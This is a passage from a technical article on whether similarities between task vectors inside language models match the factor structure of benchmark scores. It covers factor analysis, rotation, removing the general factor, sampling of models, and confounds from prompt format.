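These findings show where task vectors exist and how they behave, but not whether the same pairs of tasks lie close together in every model. Two models could both separate natural tasks from altered ones and still differ in whether opposites are nearer to plurals or to translation. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a single model. Extracting vectors for the same tasks from several models of different families takes little compute compared with scoring a hundred models on benchmarks. If the models' task-vector similarity matrices correlate well, one can average them and compare the average with the performance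 similarity matrix. If they don't, one should report the spread across models alongside any single model's correlation with the performance similarity matrix.

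## Fitting capability factors to benchmark scores

The entries of a performance similarity matrix depend on which models are included and how the analyst processes their scores. These choices also affect which capability factors are found, and published analyses have reported between one and eight factors.

### Preparing the scores

Accuracy tends to rise with the size of a model along an S-shaped curve, flat near the level of guessing and flat again near 100%. Factor models assume straight lines. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* straightens the curve by replacing each score $b$ with (apart from constants of scale)

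$$b' = \log\frac{b-c}{1-b}$$

where $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, 0.5 for a task with two options. Take such a task with 250 questions. A model that goes from 190 to 192 correct answers gains 0.06 on the new scale, while one that goes from 247 to 249 gains 1.1. That is reasonable if the last few questions really are the hardest, but two questions could easily be luck, so the transformation also magnifies noise near the ceiling. A model that scores at or below chance has no value on the new scale at all, and the analyst has to assign it one.

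Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, which the transformation preserves, so a performance similarity matrix built from Spearman correlations is the same with or without it. Analysts usually fit factors to Pearson correlations, though, and these do depend on whether the scores are transformed.

The columns also need a common scale. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, with standard deviations ranging from 11 to 31 percentage points. The most variable test would contribute about eight times as much variance as the least variable one to a principal component analysis of the raw percentages. Standardizing each column to mean 0 and variance 1 removes this difference, as does working from correlations.

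### Total variance and shared variance

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, then for the next most variable sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It makes no distinction between the variance a task shares with other tasks and the variance peculiar to it. Factor analysis separates the two:

$$R \approx \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

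Here $R$ is the matrix of correlations between tasks, and $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, with one row per task. The diagonal matrix $\Psi$ holds each task's unique variance, which comes from things like odd wording, wrong answer keys and luck.

Suppose three tasks correlate at 0.6 with each other, and a fourth correlates with none of them. Principal component analysis returns a first component with 55% of the variance and a second with 25%, but the second is just the fourth task. Factor analysis returns one factor, on which the three related tasks load at about 0.77, and puts the fourth task's variance into $\Psi$. Factor analysis suits the comparison with task vectors better, because the comparison uses only the off-diagonal entries of the correlation matrix and $\Psi$ affects only the diagonal.

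*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied principal component analysis and factor analysis to real scores from 60 models on 44 benchmarks. After the first, the principal components only loosely resembled the factors, and several of them mainly reflected a single benchmark. Factor analysis also reproduced the correlations between benchmarks with less error.

They also give a less convincing argument, based on human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of a model's factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those preferences, compared with 0.28 for the average of its component scores. But a plain average of the benchmark scores reached about 0.86, so agreement with Chatbot Arena is weak evidence of which method finds the right structure.

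The construct-validity study instead tested how well its factor-based model predicted scores on 19 tasks held out from the fit. The model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of them, but the average difference was well within what chance could produce.

### Choosing the number of factors

Each principal component has an eigenvalue, which is its variance. Each standardized task has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue of 3 has as much variance as three tasks have in total. Parallel analysis uses the eigenvalues to determine how many factors to keep.

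1. Compute the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix.
2. Generate many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns, and compute their eigenvalues.
3. Going down from the largest, keep factors for as long as the real eigenvalue exceeds the typical random one of the same rank.

The threshold depends on the number of models and tasks. The largest random eigenvalue is typically about 3.5 with 29 models and 27 tasks, but about 1.1 with 4,395 models and 19 tasks. A modest factor can therefore be well above the threshold in the large sample but below it in the small one.

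A strong general factor also makes it harder for other factors to pass. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of tasks, so a large first eigenvalue leaves less for the rest, while the random tables have no such first factor. If one factor explains 75% of the variance in 10 benchmarks, the other nine eigenvalues add up to 2.5. With 156 models, the second eigenvalue from the random tables is about 1.3, so a second factor would have to explain roughly half of the remaining variance. Parallel analysis can therefore return a single factor even when real groups of tasks exist. Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that the method finds the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

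Maimon and colleagues used an older rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and also required the factors together to explain at least 85% of the variance. The eigenvalue rule is lenient because even tables of random numbers have some eigenvalues above 1. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which selects the number of factors beyond which adding more improves the fit only slightly.

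### Why the axes are arbitrary

Factor analysis determines the loadings only up to a rotation. Let $Q$ be any rotation matrix, so that $QQ^{\top} = I$, and replace $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda Q$. Then

$$(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)^{\top} = \Lambda QQ^{\top}\Lambda^{\top} = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$$

so the fitted correlations do not change at all, and no amount of data can favour one set of loadings over the other.

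Suppose tasks A and B each have loadings of 0.8 and 0.3 on two factors, and tasks C and D each have loadings of 0.8 and −0.3. This looks like a strong general factor plus a weaker contrast between the two pairs. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.78 and 0.35 for A and B, and to 0.35 and 0.78 for C and D. This looks like two separate abilities and no general factor. Both sets of loadings give the same correlations between tasks, such as 0.73 between A and B and 0.55 between A and C.

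Analysts choose a rotation to make the factors easier to interpret. Varimax, a common choice, pushes each loading towards either zero or a large value. Oblimin does something similar but lets the factors correlate, so the fitted correlations are $\Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top}$, where $\Phi$ is the matrix of correlations between factors. Factor names such as "reasoning" and "comprehension" describe the axes after rotation, so comparing task vectors with a particular named factor would be a mistake. The right comparison is with the fitted task-by-task correlations, which are the same under every rotation, though they depend on how many factors the analyst keeps.

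### What the published analyses found

Burnell and colleagues analysed models from 2020 to 2023. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, meaning predicting the next token of ordinary text (31%), and reasoning (17%). They acknowledge that the fit was poor and attribute this to the small sample.

Their reasoning factor also depends heavily on two models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, have reasoning scores of 3.11 and 3.58, while no other model scores above 1.04. These two models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning across the sample, based on the squared scores. A second, Bayesian analysis found much the same groups of tasks, but it used the same 29 models.

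Ilić and Gignac analyzed benchmark scores from 591 language models. They expected to find four abilities borrowed from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular domains. That structure did not fit the scores, but a *bifactor model* did. In a bifactor model, every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a group factor. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. The only group factor combined the knowledge and reading tests, with an average loading of 0.50. The exact form is provisional, because they chose it after other versions failed and had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors implied.

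Ruan and colleagues found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores across eight benchmarks. It was roughly a weighted average of all eight. The second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming.

Maimon and colleagues report eight factors, the most of any of the more recent analyses. Some of these factors are better supported than others. Nine benchmarks load at 0.78 or more on the factor labeled general language understanding, but no benchmark loads above 0.38 on the one labeled social and ethical judgment. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used parallel analysis and found only one factor, which explains 75% of the variance.

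The construct-validity study covers 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language puzzles. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. With untransformed scores, the first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. With transformed scores and model size added as a cause of the factors, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The study concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of model size.

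But the paper's own results show that the transformation split the dominant factor, since the shares were 41%, 37% and 14% with transformed scores and no information about size. The factors in these models could also correlate with one another, so some of the general factor may have moved into those correlations.

*BenchScope* analysed 4,576 models on six benchmarks and estimated about 1.7 effective dimensions. An effective dimension is a way of counting without a cut-off. A common version is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues $\mu_k$,

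$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_k \mu_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \mu_k^2}$$

which equals 6 for six unrelated benchmarks and 1 for six identical ones. By this formula, six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.71 would have an effective dimension of 1.7. A fractional value like this doesn't mean that there are nearly two abilities, only that the variance is quite unevenly spread.

| Study | Models | Tasks | How the number was chosen | Result | Largest share of variance |
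|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 factors | 33% after rotation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of competing models | 1 general, 1 group factor | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Predictive results | 3 components | Nearly 80% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, 85% of variance | 8 factors | – |
| *Quantifying construct validity* | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 factors | 72% of shared variance |
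| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 factor | 75% |
| *BenchScope* | 4,576 | 6 | Effective dimension | About 1.7 | – |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Each factor needs several tasks to define it, so 10 benchmarks could hardly yield eight factors, while 44 can. Studies also use different rules for when to stop adding factors, and some report the percentage of shared variance explained while others report the percentage of total variance. The same 72% is a smaller amount of variance when it is measured against shared variance.

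Rotation hides a further similarity. For $n$ tasks with an average correlation of $\bar r$, the equally weighted sum of the scores already captures a fraction

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\bar r}{n} = \bar r + \frac{1-\bar r}{n}$$

of the variance, and the first principal component must capture at least as much. The average correlation of 0.56 that Burnell and colleagues report therefore implies a first component with at least 58% of the variance. For Ilić and Gignac, whose average was 0.73, the minimum is 75%. The three fairly even factors of the first study and the one dominant factor of the second are closer than they look, because rotation had spread the variance of a strong first component over three axes.

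### Removing the general factor

The factor that dominates all these tables can spoil a comparison with task vectors even when the underlying groups match perfectly. Suppose tasks 1 to 4 have loadings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 on a general factor. Tasks 1 and 2 also share a group factor, with loadings of 0.3, and tasks 3 and 4 share another, again with loadings of 0.3. The correlations are then

$$r_{12} = 0.9\times 0.9 + 0.3\times 0.3 = 0.90$$

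$$r_{34} = 0.5\times 0.5 + 0.3\times 0.3 = 0.34$$

and $0.9\times 0.5 = 0.45$ for each of the four cross pairs.

Suppose an internal similarity matrix has exactly these groups, with 1 for the pairs (1,2) and (3,4) and 0 for the cross pairs. The Pearson correlation between the two tables is only 0.44. The Spearman correlation is zero because, in the other table, one matching pair ranks above all the cross pairs and the other ranks below them.

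The general part of each correlation is the product of the two tasks' general loadings. Subtracting it leaves 0.09 for both matching pairs and 0 for the rest. Both measures of agreement then equal 1.

The unequal loadings cause the problem. If all four tasks had a general loading of 0.7, the general factor would add 0.49 to every correlation, and $r$ would be 1 without correction. In Ilić and Gignac's model, the general loadings range from 0.64 to 0.96, so the general factor adds between about 0.4 and 0.9 to a correlation. The group factor adds only about 0.25 to the correlation between two tests with average loadings on it. An uncorrected comparison on data like these would mostly test whether the internal similarities follow the general loadings.

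Real tables also contain sampling error. The standard error of a correlation $r$ over $N$ independent models is roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{N}$. For a correlation of 0.45, this is 0.15 with 29 models and 0.03 with 591, whereas the group factors in the example contribute only 0.09. When one factor dominates, the remaining structure can easily be smaller than the noise in a sample like that of Burnell and colleagues, so a failure to match is weak evidence of a real difference. Subtracting the general factor does not reduce this error, so a corrected table from few models can be mostly noise.

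In practice, the analyst must first estimate the general loadings. The easiest way is to fit a single factor and keep the residuals, but the factor also absorbs some of the group structure. For the four tasks above, the best-fitting single factor (by least squares on the six correlations) has loadings of about 0.94 and 0.51. The residuals are 0.02 for the pair (1,2), 0.08 for (3,4) and −0.02 for the cross pairs, and their match with the internal matrix is about 0.90 instead of 1. A bifactor model avoids this problem by estimating the general and group factors together, provided that the analyst specifies the right groups. The groups should not come from the internal matrix, because that would partly build in the agreement.

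A simpler method is to compute each model's average score, use linear regression to predict scores on each task from that average, and correlate the residuals. If the average includes the tasks under study, each model's residuals sum to zero, which pushes the correlations towards negative values, as centring task vectors does to their similarities. Using an average over other benchmarks avoids this.

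Correlating residuals also rescales them, because it divides each matching pair's residual covariance of 0.09 by the variance that the general factor leaves in those tasks. This gives 0.47 for the pair (1,2) but 0.12 for (3,4), and lowers the Pearson match in the example to 0.81, although the rank correlation is still 0.98. Using the residual covariances avoids the rescaling. Both versions are worth reporting, because tasks with very high general loadings have little variance left, and dividing by it can turn a very small covariance into a large correlation.

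### Choosing the models

Standard errors like those above assume that the models are independent, but language models are often closely related. Anyone can fine-tune an open model and submit the result to a public leaderboard, so thousands of entries may derive from a few base models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, identified partly by their scores and partly by their names, until 591 remained. The results were very similar for samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. Near-duplicates therefore seem to have had little effect on the general pattern in that study, but they make the results look more certain than they are.

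A formula from survey sampling gives a feel for the size of the problem. If $N$ models come in families of $m$, and members of a family are correlated at $\rho$, the sample is worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Maimon and colleagues had 60 models from 24 families, or 2.5 per family. If $\rho$ were 0.8 (an invented figure), their sample would be worth about 27. They tested the stability of their factors by leaving out 30% of the models at random, and the factors turned by less than 14 degrees. This is a milder test than it seems, because close relatives of the omitted models usually stayed in. Leaving out whole families would be stricter, and one can compute error bars in the same way, by resampling families instead of single models.

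Model size is a second source of correlation. If scores on two tasks each correlate at 0.7 with log model size, they will correlate at 0.49 with each other even if the tasks have nothing else in common. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, log size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.49 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters.

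Size does not explain all of the correlation, however. When the construct-validity study removed the best-fitting curve for size from each of its 19 subtasks, the average Spearman correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

The remaining 0.48 may still reflect scale, because the number of parameters doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on. Ruan and colleagues estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Within each model family, their first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an $R^2$ above 0.9, although some families were more capable than others at the same compute. Compute is therefore the better variable to control for where developers publish the amount of training data. Restricting the sample to models with similar compute would also control for scale, but would leave fewer models.

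Differences in how the models were trained can themselves create factors. Burnell and colleagues included models with and without instruction tuning, which is further training on following users' instructions. Instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with their language-modelling factor and at 0.44 with their reasoning factor, so some of the distance between the two factors may come from combining both kinds of model in one table. Ruan and colleagues used only base models in their main analysis, and Maimon and colleagues used only instruction-tuned ones. The model that supplies the task vectors should preferably be the same kind as the models that supply the scores.

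Ceilings have the opposite effect and hide correlations. If almost every model scores between 97% and 100% on a task, most of the differences between models are luck, and luck on one task doesn't predict luck on another. An observed correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_i\,q_j}$$

where $q_i$ is the reliability of task $i$, the share of its variance that would reappear on a fresh set of questions. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the observed value is 0.48. Simple tasks with good task vectors, such as singular–plural, are the most exposed.

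Harder versions of the same tasks, for instance with rarer words, would help restore the variation in scores. Adding small, weak models to the sample also restores it, but widens the range of model sizes and so strengthens the general factor. The added models can also change the group factors. In the construct-validity study, scores on one factor began to rise only in the larger models, so that factor would probably not have appeared in a sample of small models.

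The comparison has to use scores from models as their developers released them, with a record of what is known about their training. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) instead fine-tuned every model on a benchmark's task before testing it. The resulting score matrix had a rank of nearly one, which means that a single score per model reproduced almost the whole table. Some of the group structure in ordinary benchmark scores therefore seems to come from differences in how well each model's training happened to prepare it for each benchmark. Equal preparation removes that distortion, but it also leaves almost nothing to compare with task vectors once the general factor is subtracted.

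## Choosing tasks and separating content from format

Most function vectors come from short word tasks and most capability factors from long benchmarks, so the comparison needs tasks that suit both methods. Each task has to be one that a single vector can represent, and models have to differ in how well they perform it.

Word tasks meet the first condition better than the second. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) had to leave multiple-choice questions out of a comparison of right and wrong answers because accuracy on them was above 90%. Models are less reliable when they have to produce the word themselves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* that the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on opposites could differ by a factor of four depending on the prompt. Some of the variation in scores on a word task may therefore come from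 how well one prompt suits each model, so scores should be averaged over several prompts.

### Getting vectors and scores for the same tasks

One option is to score many models of varied strength on the existing word tasks, which would take fairly little computing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, with at most 1,000 questions from each. This produced up to three million answers and took about 1,050 hours on H200 chips. Forty word tasks with 200 questions each would need only 424,000 answers from the same models, most of them one word long.

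The drawback is that the resulting factors would describe word tasks and might have little to do with a "reasoning" factor fitted to mathematical word problems. Many of the tasks might also be too easy. Desai and colleagues dropped any benchmark where the normalized gap between the best and median models was below 0.05. Only four benchmarks were dropped under this rule, but word tasks would probably be dropped more often.

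If a model replies "The opposite of hot is cold" and the scorer accepts only "cold", the score measures whether the model followed the format. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an older collection of benchmark results. The rankings correlated at 0.74 on average for ten benchmarks, but at only 0.25 for four that required free answers to match a label exactly. HELM's prompts included examples, and theirs did not. The comparison covers only three models, so the exact numbers mean little, but it is a good reason to score models with the same kind of prompt that supplies the vectors.

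A second option is to split benchmarks into narrow subtasks. Desai and colleagues released each model's scores on individual questions, so one could regroup the questions and compute new scores without running any model. These scores would be less reliable because each subtask has fewer questions. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 6.5 with 50. Many subtasks would also still take several steps, and single vectors often fail on multi-step tasks.

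Some researchers have tried to extend these methods beyond word pairs. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tries to build a function vector for understanding negated sentences. Yang and colleagues studied two-step tasks, such as finding the country a park is in and then that country's capital. They recovered between 12% and 50% of the models' performance by activating attention heads for both steps. This result is encouraging, but the method uses two sets of heads, so it doesn't produce the single vector that an internal similarity matrix needs.

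Building a new set of tasks for both purposes takes the most work, because someone has to write the questions, check the answers, run the injection tests and score the models. But it is the only option that gives full control over content and format, which matters because both tables depend heavily on format. A reasonable compromise is to write new formats for existing word pairs.

### Function vectors group tasks by format

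In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) crossed seven relations (opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals) with three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English). They used 50 prompts for each combination, or 1,050 in total. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and chose the function-vector heads by their average indirect effect across all the formats.

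The function vectors grouped by question format. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, vectors for different relations in the same format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice formats were nearly perpendicular.

The multiple-choice vectors still clustered when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer with the word itself, as in the open-ended prompts, instead of a letter, so the type of answer doesn't explain the clustering. Neither does the number of examples, which was five in the open-ended prompts and three in the multiple-choice prompts, because the 2025 experiments had given the same pattern with five examples in every format. The choice of heads doesn't seem to be responsible either, since inserting activations from one format into another mostly identified the same heads.

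Another possible cause is that the wrong options were drawn at random from the answers to other questions about the same relation. For the opposite of "spherical", the options were "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy". Only "flat" has anything to do with "spherical", so a model could choose it without identifying the relation. The same shortcut would work for synonyms, translations and plurals. If models use it, the multiple-choice tasks are almost the same task, and their vectors should be similar.

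This can't be the full explanation, because the heads that matter in all three formats still separated the relations to some extent within multiple-choice prompts. A new task set could prevent the shortcut by giving every relation the same options. If the word is "hot" and the options are "cold", "scorching", "chaud" and "temperature", the right answer depends on whether the examples show opposites, synonyms, translations or categories. These questions would also be harder, which would reduce the ceiling effect.

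The near-perpendicular vectors need some care too. Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors contain no content representation that is shared across formats and linearly accessible. But suppose that each vector is the sum of a format part with 90% of the squared length and a content part with 10%, all perpendicular to one another. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine of 0.90. The same relation in two formats has a cosine of only

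$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$$

even though its content part is identical in both. A small shared part could therefore hide behind a low raw cosine. Subtracting the mean vector of each format before comparing across formats would reveal it.

There is causal evidence that activations share some content across prompt formats. Opiełka and colleagues inserted activations from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts, and the best single head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02, perhaps because answering a multiple-choice question also requires comparing the options.

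### Concept vectors and what they give up

Concept vectors are built from a different set of heads, which Opiełka and colleagues select by representational similarity analysis. For each head, they compute the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They then score the head by how well these cosines correlate with labels that are 1 for pairs expressing the same relation, whatever their format, and 0 for all other pairs. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

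The resulting vectors grouped mainly by relation in all four models. They still contained some information about format, since vectors for prompts of the same question type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.55 in the larger Llama.

The two selection methods pick out different heads as the most important, although their rankings are not completely unrelated. Their top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models. In the smaller Llama, their top 100 had 28 heads in common, while two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten. The two kinds of head also occur in similar layers.

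Opiełka and colleagues then tested whether the vectors could steer a model toward one relation when the prompt mixed examples of it with examples of English-to-French translation. Models tended to continue with translation. For the query "salty", the larger Llama gave a 49% probability to the start of the French word and 2% to "sweet".

| Source of the opposites vector | Main effect of function vector | Main effect of concept vector |
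|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open-ended French | French word beginnings "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple-choice English | Opening bracket +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

This one query illustrates the general result. Function vectors usually steered more strongly when they came from the same format as the prompt. Concept vectors had smaller effects on average, but their effects depended less on the source format.

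Concept vectors don't work when the prompt contains no examples of the relation. They can strengthen a task the prompt already demonstrates but can't start one, so they fail the injection test and are not task vectors in the strict sense. A match between concept vectors and benchmark scores would be evidence about how the model represents relations, and only indirectly about what makes it perform them.

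The selection also affects the measured similarities. A head's score drops whenever it represents prompts for two different relations as more alike than prompts for the same relation. The method therefore tends to exclude heads that represent different relations, for example opposites and synonyms, almost identically, even though the comparison is meant to detect this kind of similarity. Choosing the heads with one set of relations and computing the similarity matrix on another would reduce the problem.

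Some tasks may have no concept vector. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next", using familiar lists such as weekdays as well as arbitrary rows of letters or words. They found no vector that stayed the same across these versions. The representations seemed to depend on the particular list, or on whether the items were letters or words. They found that concept vectors became less dependent on format as the number of examples grew, with the largest change between one example and two.

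### Examples and instructions

A prompt can also specify a task by describing it, without examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used about 50 of the word tasks collected by Todd and colleagues. Their corrupted prompts contained unrelated text about as probable under the model as the instructions, instead of shuffled examples. In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

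But instructions and examples mostly relied on different heads. Their top 20 heads had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random sets of 20 heads from an 8-billion-parameter model would share about 0.4 on average, so the two mechanisms are related. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, but they may not contain different information, because adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models.

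Yang and colleagues found a representation that is more widely shared. They converted the output of individual attention heads into words and found that some heads, which they call *lexical task heads*, describe the task. For example, some heads give "opposite" and "reverse" on the opposites task, and some give "cities" on the capitals task. A head counts as a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of prompts of a given style, its top ten words include at least one from a list of terms for the task.

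In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads across 17 tasks. Yang and colleagues also found that average activations from either style had similar effects when inserted into prompts that contained only the query. Inserting them recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so the lexical heads are only part of the mechanism. These heads are also largely separate from the function-vector heads.

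The two results are compatible, because a model may have one representation of a task that depends on how the prompt presents it and another that doesn't. However, both styles that Yang and colleagues compared mostly ask for an open answer, so their result doesn't show that lexical heads would also be the same in multiple-choice questions.

Lexical heads could provide another internal similarity matrix, since similar tasks share more of them than unrelated tasks do. However, the tasks' word lists would influence the result. For example, naming the country of a park and naming the country of a landmark have nearly the same list, with words like "country" and "nation", so they would share many heads partly because their lists overlap.

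Every task should have the same mix of instructions and examples, whichever vectors one uses. Otherwise the internal similarity matrix will show a division between tasks caused by prompt format rather than content.

### Benchmark scores also depend on format

Format affects benchmark scores as well as task vectors. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reviews studies in which scores depended on the answer format and the scoring procedure as well as on the question. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, let a model pick the least implausible option. For models that answer questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that harmless changes to option labels and separators often reversed the ranking of models. It also found only a weak to moderate correlation between multiple-choice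 and open-ended accuracy.

Desai and colleagues measured how format affects the correlations between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). They predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers graded by exact match, and free answers graded by another language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept.

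Most of the format effect seems to come from using a language model as judge. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between judged benchmarks and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. Multiple-choice and exact-match benchmarks did not separate clearly. Word tasks don't need a judge, so their score correlations may depend less on format than these figures suggest.

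Existing benchmarks also make it hard to separate content from format, because authors tend to use particular formats for particular concepts. For example, most of the free-answer refusal benchmarks use a judge. A regression can only partly correct for this.

### A perfect match that concerns only format

In a hypothetical example, opposites and translation each have an open-ended and a multiple-choice version. The function vectors for two tasks have a cosine of 0.9 if the tasks share a format and 0.1 otherwise. The last two columns of the table show two possible sets of correlations between scores.

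| Pair of tasks | In common | Cosine | Scores follow content | Scores follow format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open opposites, open translation | Format | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Choice opposites, choice translation | Format | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Open opposites, choice opposites | Content | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Open translation, choice translation | Content | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Open opposites, choice translation | Nothing | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
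| Choice opposites, open translation | Nothing | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If scores follow content, the high values in the two tables never fall on the same pair. Coding high values as 1 and low values as 0 doesn't change the Pearson correlation. Each table then has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9, and the product of the two is always zero, so

$$r = \frac{0 - \tfrac13\times\tfrac13}{\tfrac29} = -0.5$$

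If scores follow format, the high values in the two tables coincide exactly and $r = +1$. A researcher might conclude that the model's internal organization of tasks explains its capabilities, when the match reflects only which questions are multiple-choice.

The remedy is to present every relation in every format. Psychologists have done this since 1959, when Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring each trait with each method. Desai and colleagues adapted this approach but could not follow it fully with existing benchmarks.

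One can then compare only pairs of tasks in different formats, the last four rows of the table. The cosines in these rows are all 0.1, so the correlation is undefined. That is the right outcome, because these invented vectors contain no information about content.

Suppose instead that the cosines are 0.7 for pairs that share a format, 0.3 for pairs that share content and 0.1 for the rest, and that scores follow content. Over all six pairs the correlation is −0.19, which looks like a mismatch. Over the four cross-format pairs it is +1. The vectors do reflect content, but the larger effect of format hides this when all six pairs are included.

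Another way to remove the effect is to keep all the pairs and add a format matrix as a covariate, with 1 where two tasks share a format and 0 elsewhere. In this example, the partial correlation given the format matrix is also +1. This method keeps more data, but a single matrix assumes that every shared format adds the same amount to similarity. Multiple-choice tasks may resemble one another more than open-ended tasks do, so a separate matrix for each format is safer. It seems best to treat the cross-format comparison as the main result and the covariate analysis as a check.

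Even the cross-format comparison can give a high correlation simply because each relation resembles itself in the other format. Seven relations in two formats give 49 cross-format pairs, and seven of these pair a relation with itself, such as opposites with opposites. If only those seven stand out in both tables, the correlation is not evidence that the same *different* relations are alike in both. Repeating the calculation on the other 42 pairs tests for this.

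### Answer vocabulary, language, prompt length and difficulty

Two function vectors can be similar because their tasks share answer vocabulary, so a good task set includes relations that take the same inputs but have different answers, such as a country's capital and its currency. It should also include different relations with the same kind of answer, such as the country where a park is located and the country that uses a currency. If that isn't possible, a table of the overlap between the tasks' answers can serve as another covariate.

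Language can act like a format. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts, so part of the vector may encode something as general as "answer in a foreign language". Language can also affect scores, since models trained on more French text will probably do better on every task with French answers. An opposites task can use English or French, but translation into French always has French answers, so language and content can't be fully separated in that task. Including translation into several languages, and from French into English, helps somewhat.

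Multiple-choice prompts can be longer than open-ended prompts with the same number of examples, because they list their options. Padding the open-ended prompts with irrelevant words would equalize the length but might interfere with the task. It is simpler to check on a few tasks whether doubling the number of examples changes which pairs of tasks are most similar. This check is also worth doing for lexical task heads, since Yang and colleagues found that more examples activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly.

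Difficulty is the hardest of these to remove. Easy tasks distinguish between weak models and hard tasks between strong ones, so scores on two tasks of similar difficulty tend to correlate more than the tasks' content would justify. Hard tasks may also have weaker vectors, so difficulty, like format, could produce agreement between the tables. Choosing rarer or more common words can bring the tasks' average accuracies closer together. A table of the absolute difference in average accuracy between each pair of tasks then serves as the covariate to control for the remaining differences.

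## Testing whether the two structures agree

Once the internal and performance similarity matrices cover the same tasks, researchers can compare the two structures in four main ways: correlate the matrices, compare their clusters, compare the tasks' positions in a few dimensions, or use the task vectors to predict a new task's loadings. Researchers should choose their main test before computing anything, because no test is right for every purpose. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 measures for comparing neural representations, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) point out that there is no general ground truth for such measures to reflect.

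### Correlating the matrices

RSA, as before, takes the Spearman correlation over all pairs of different tasks,

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank} C_{ij},\ \operatorname{rank} R_{ij}\big), \qquad i<j$$

with $C$ for the cosines and $R$ for the score similarities, preferably with the general factor removed. It detects any tendency for tasks with closer vectors to have more similar scores, whether or not the tasks form groups.

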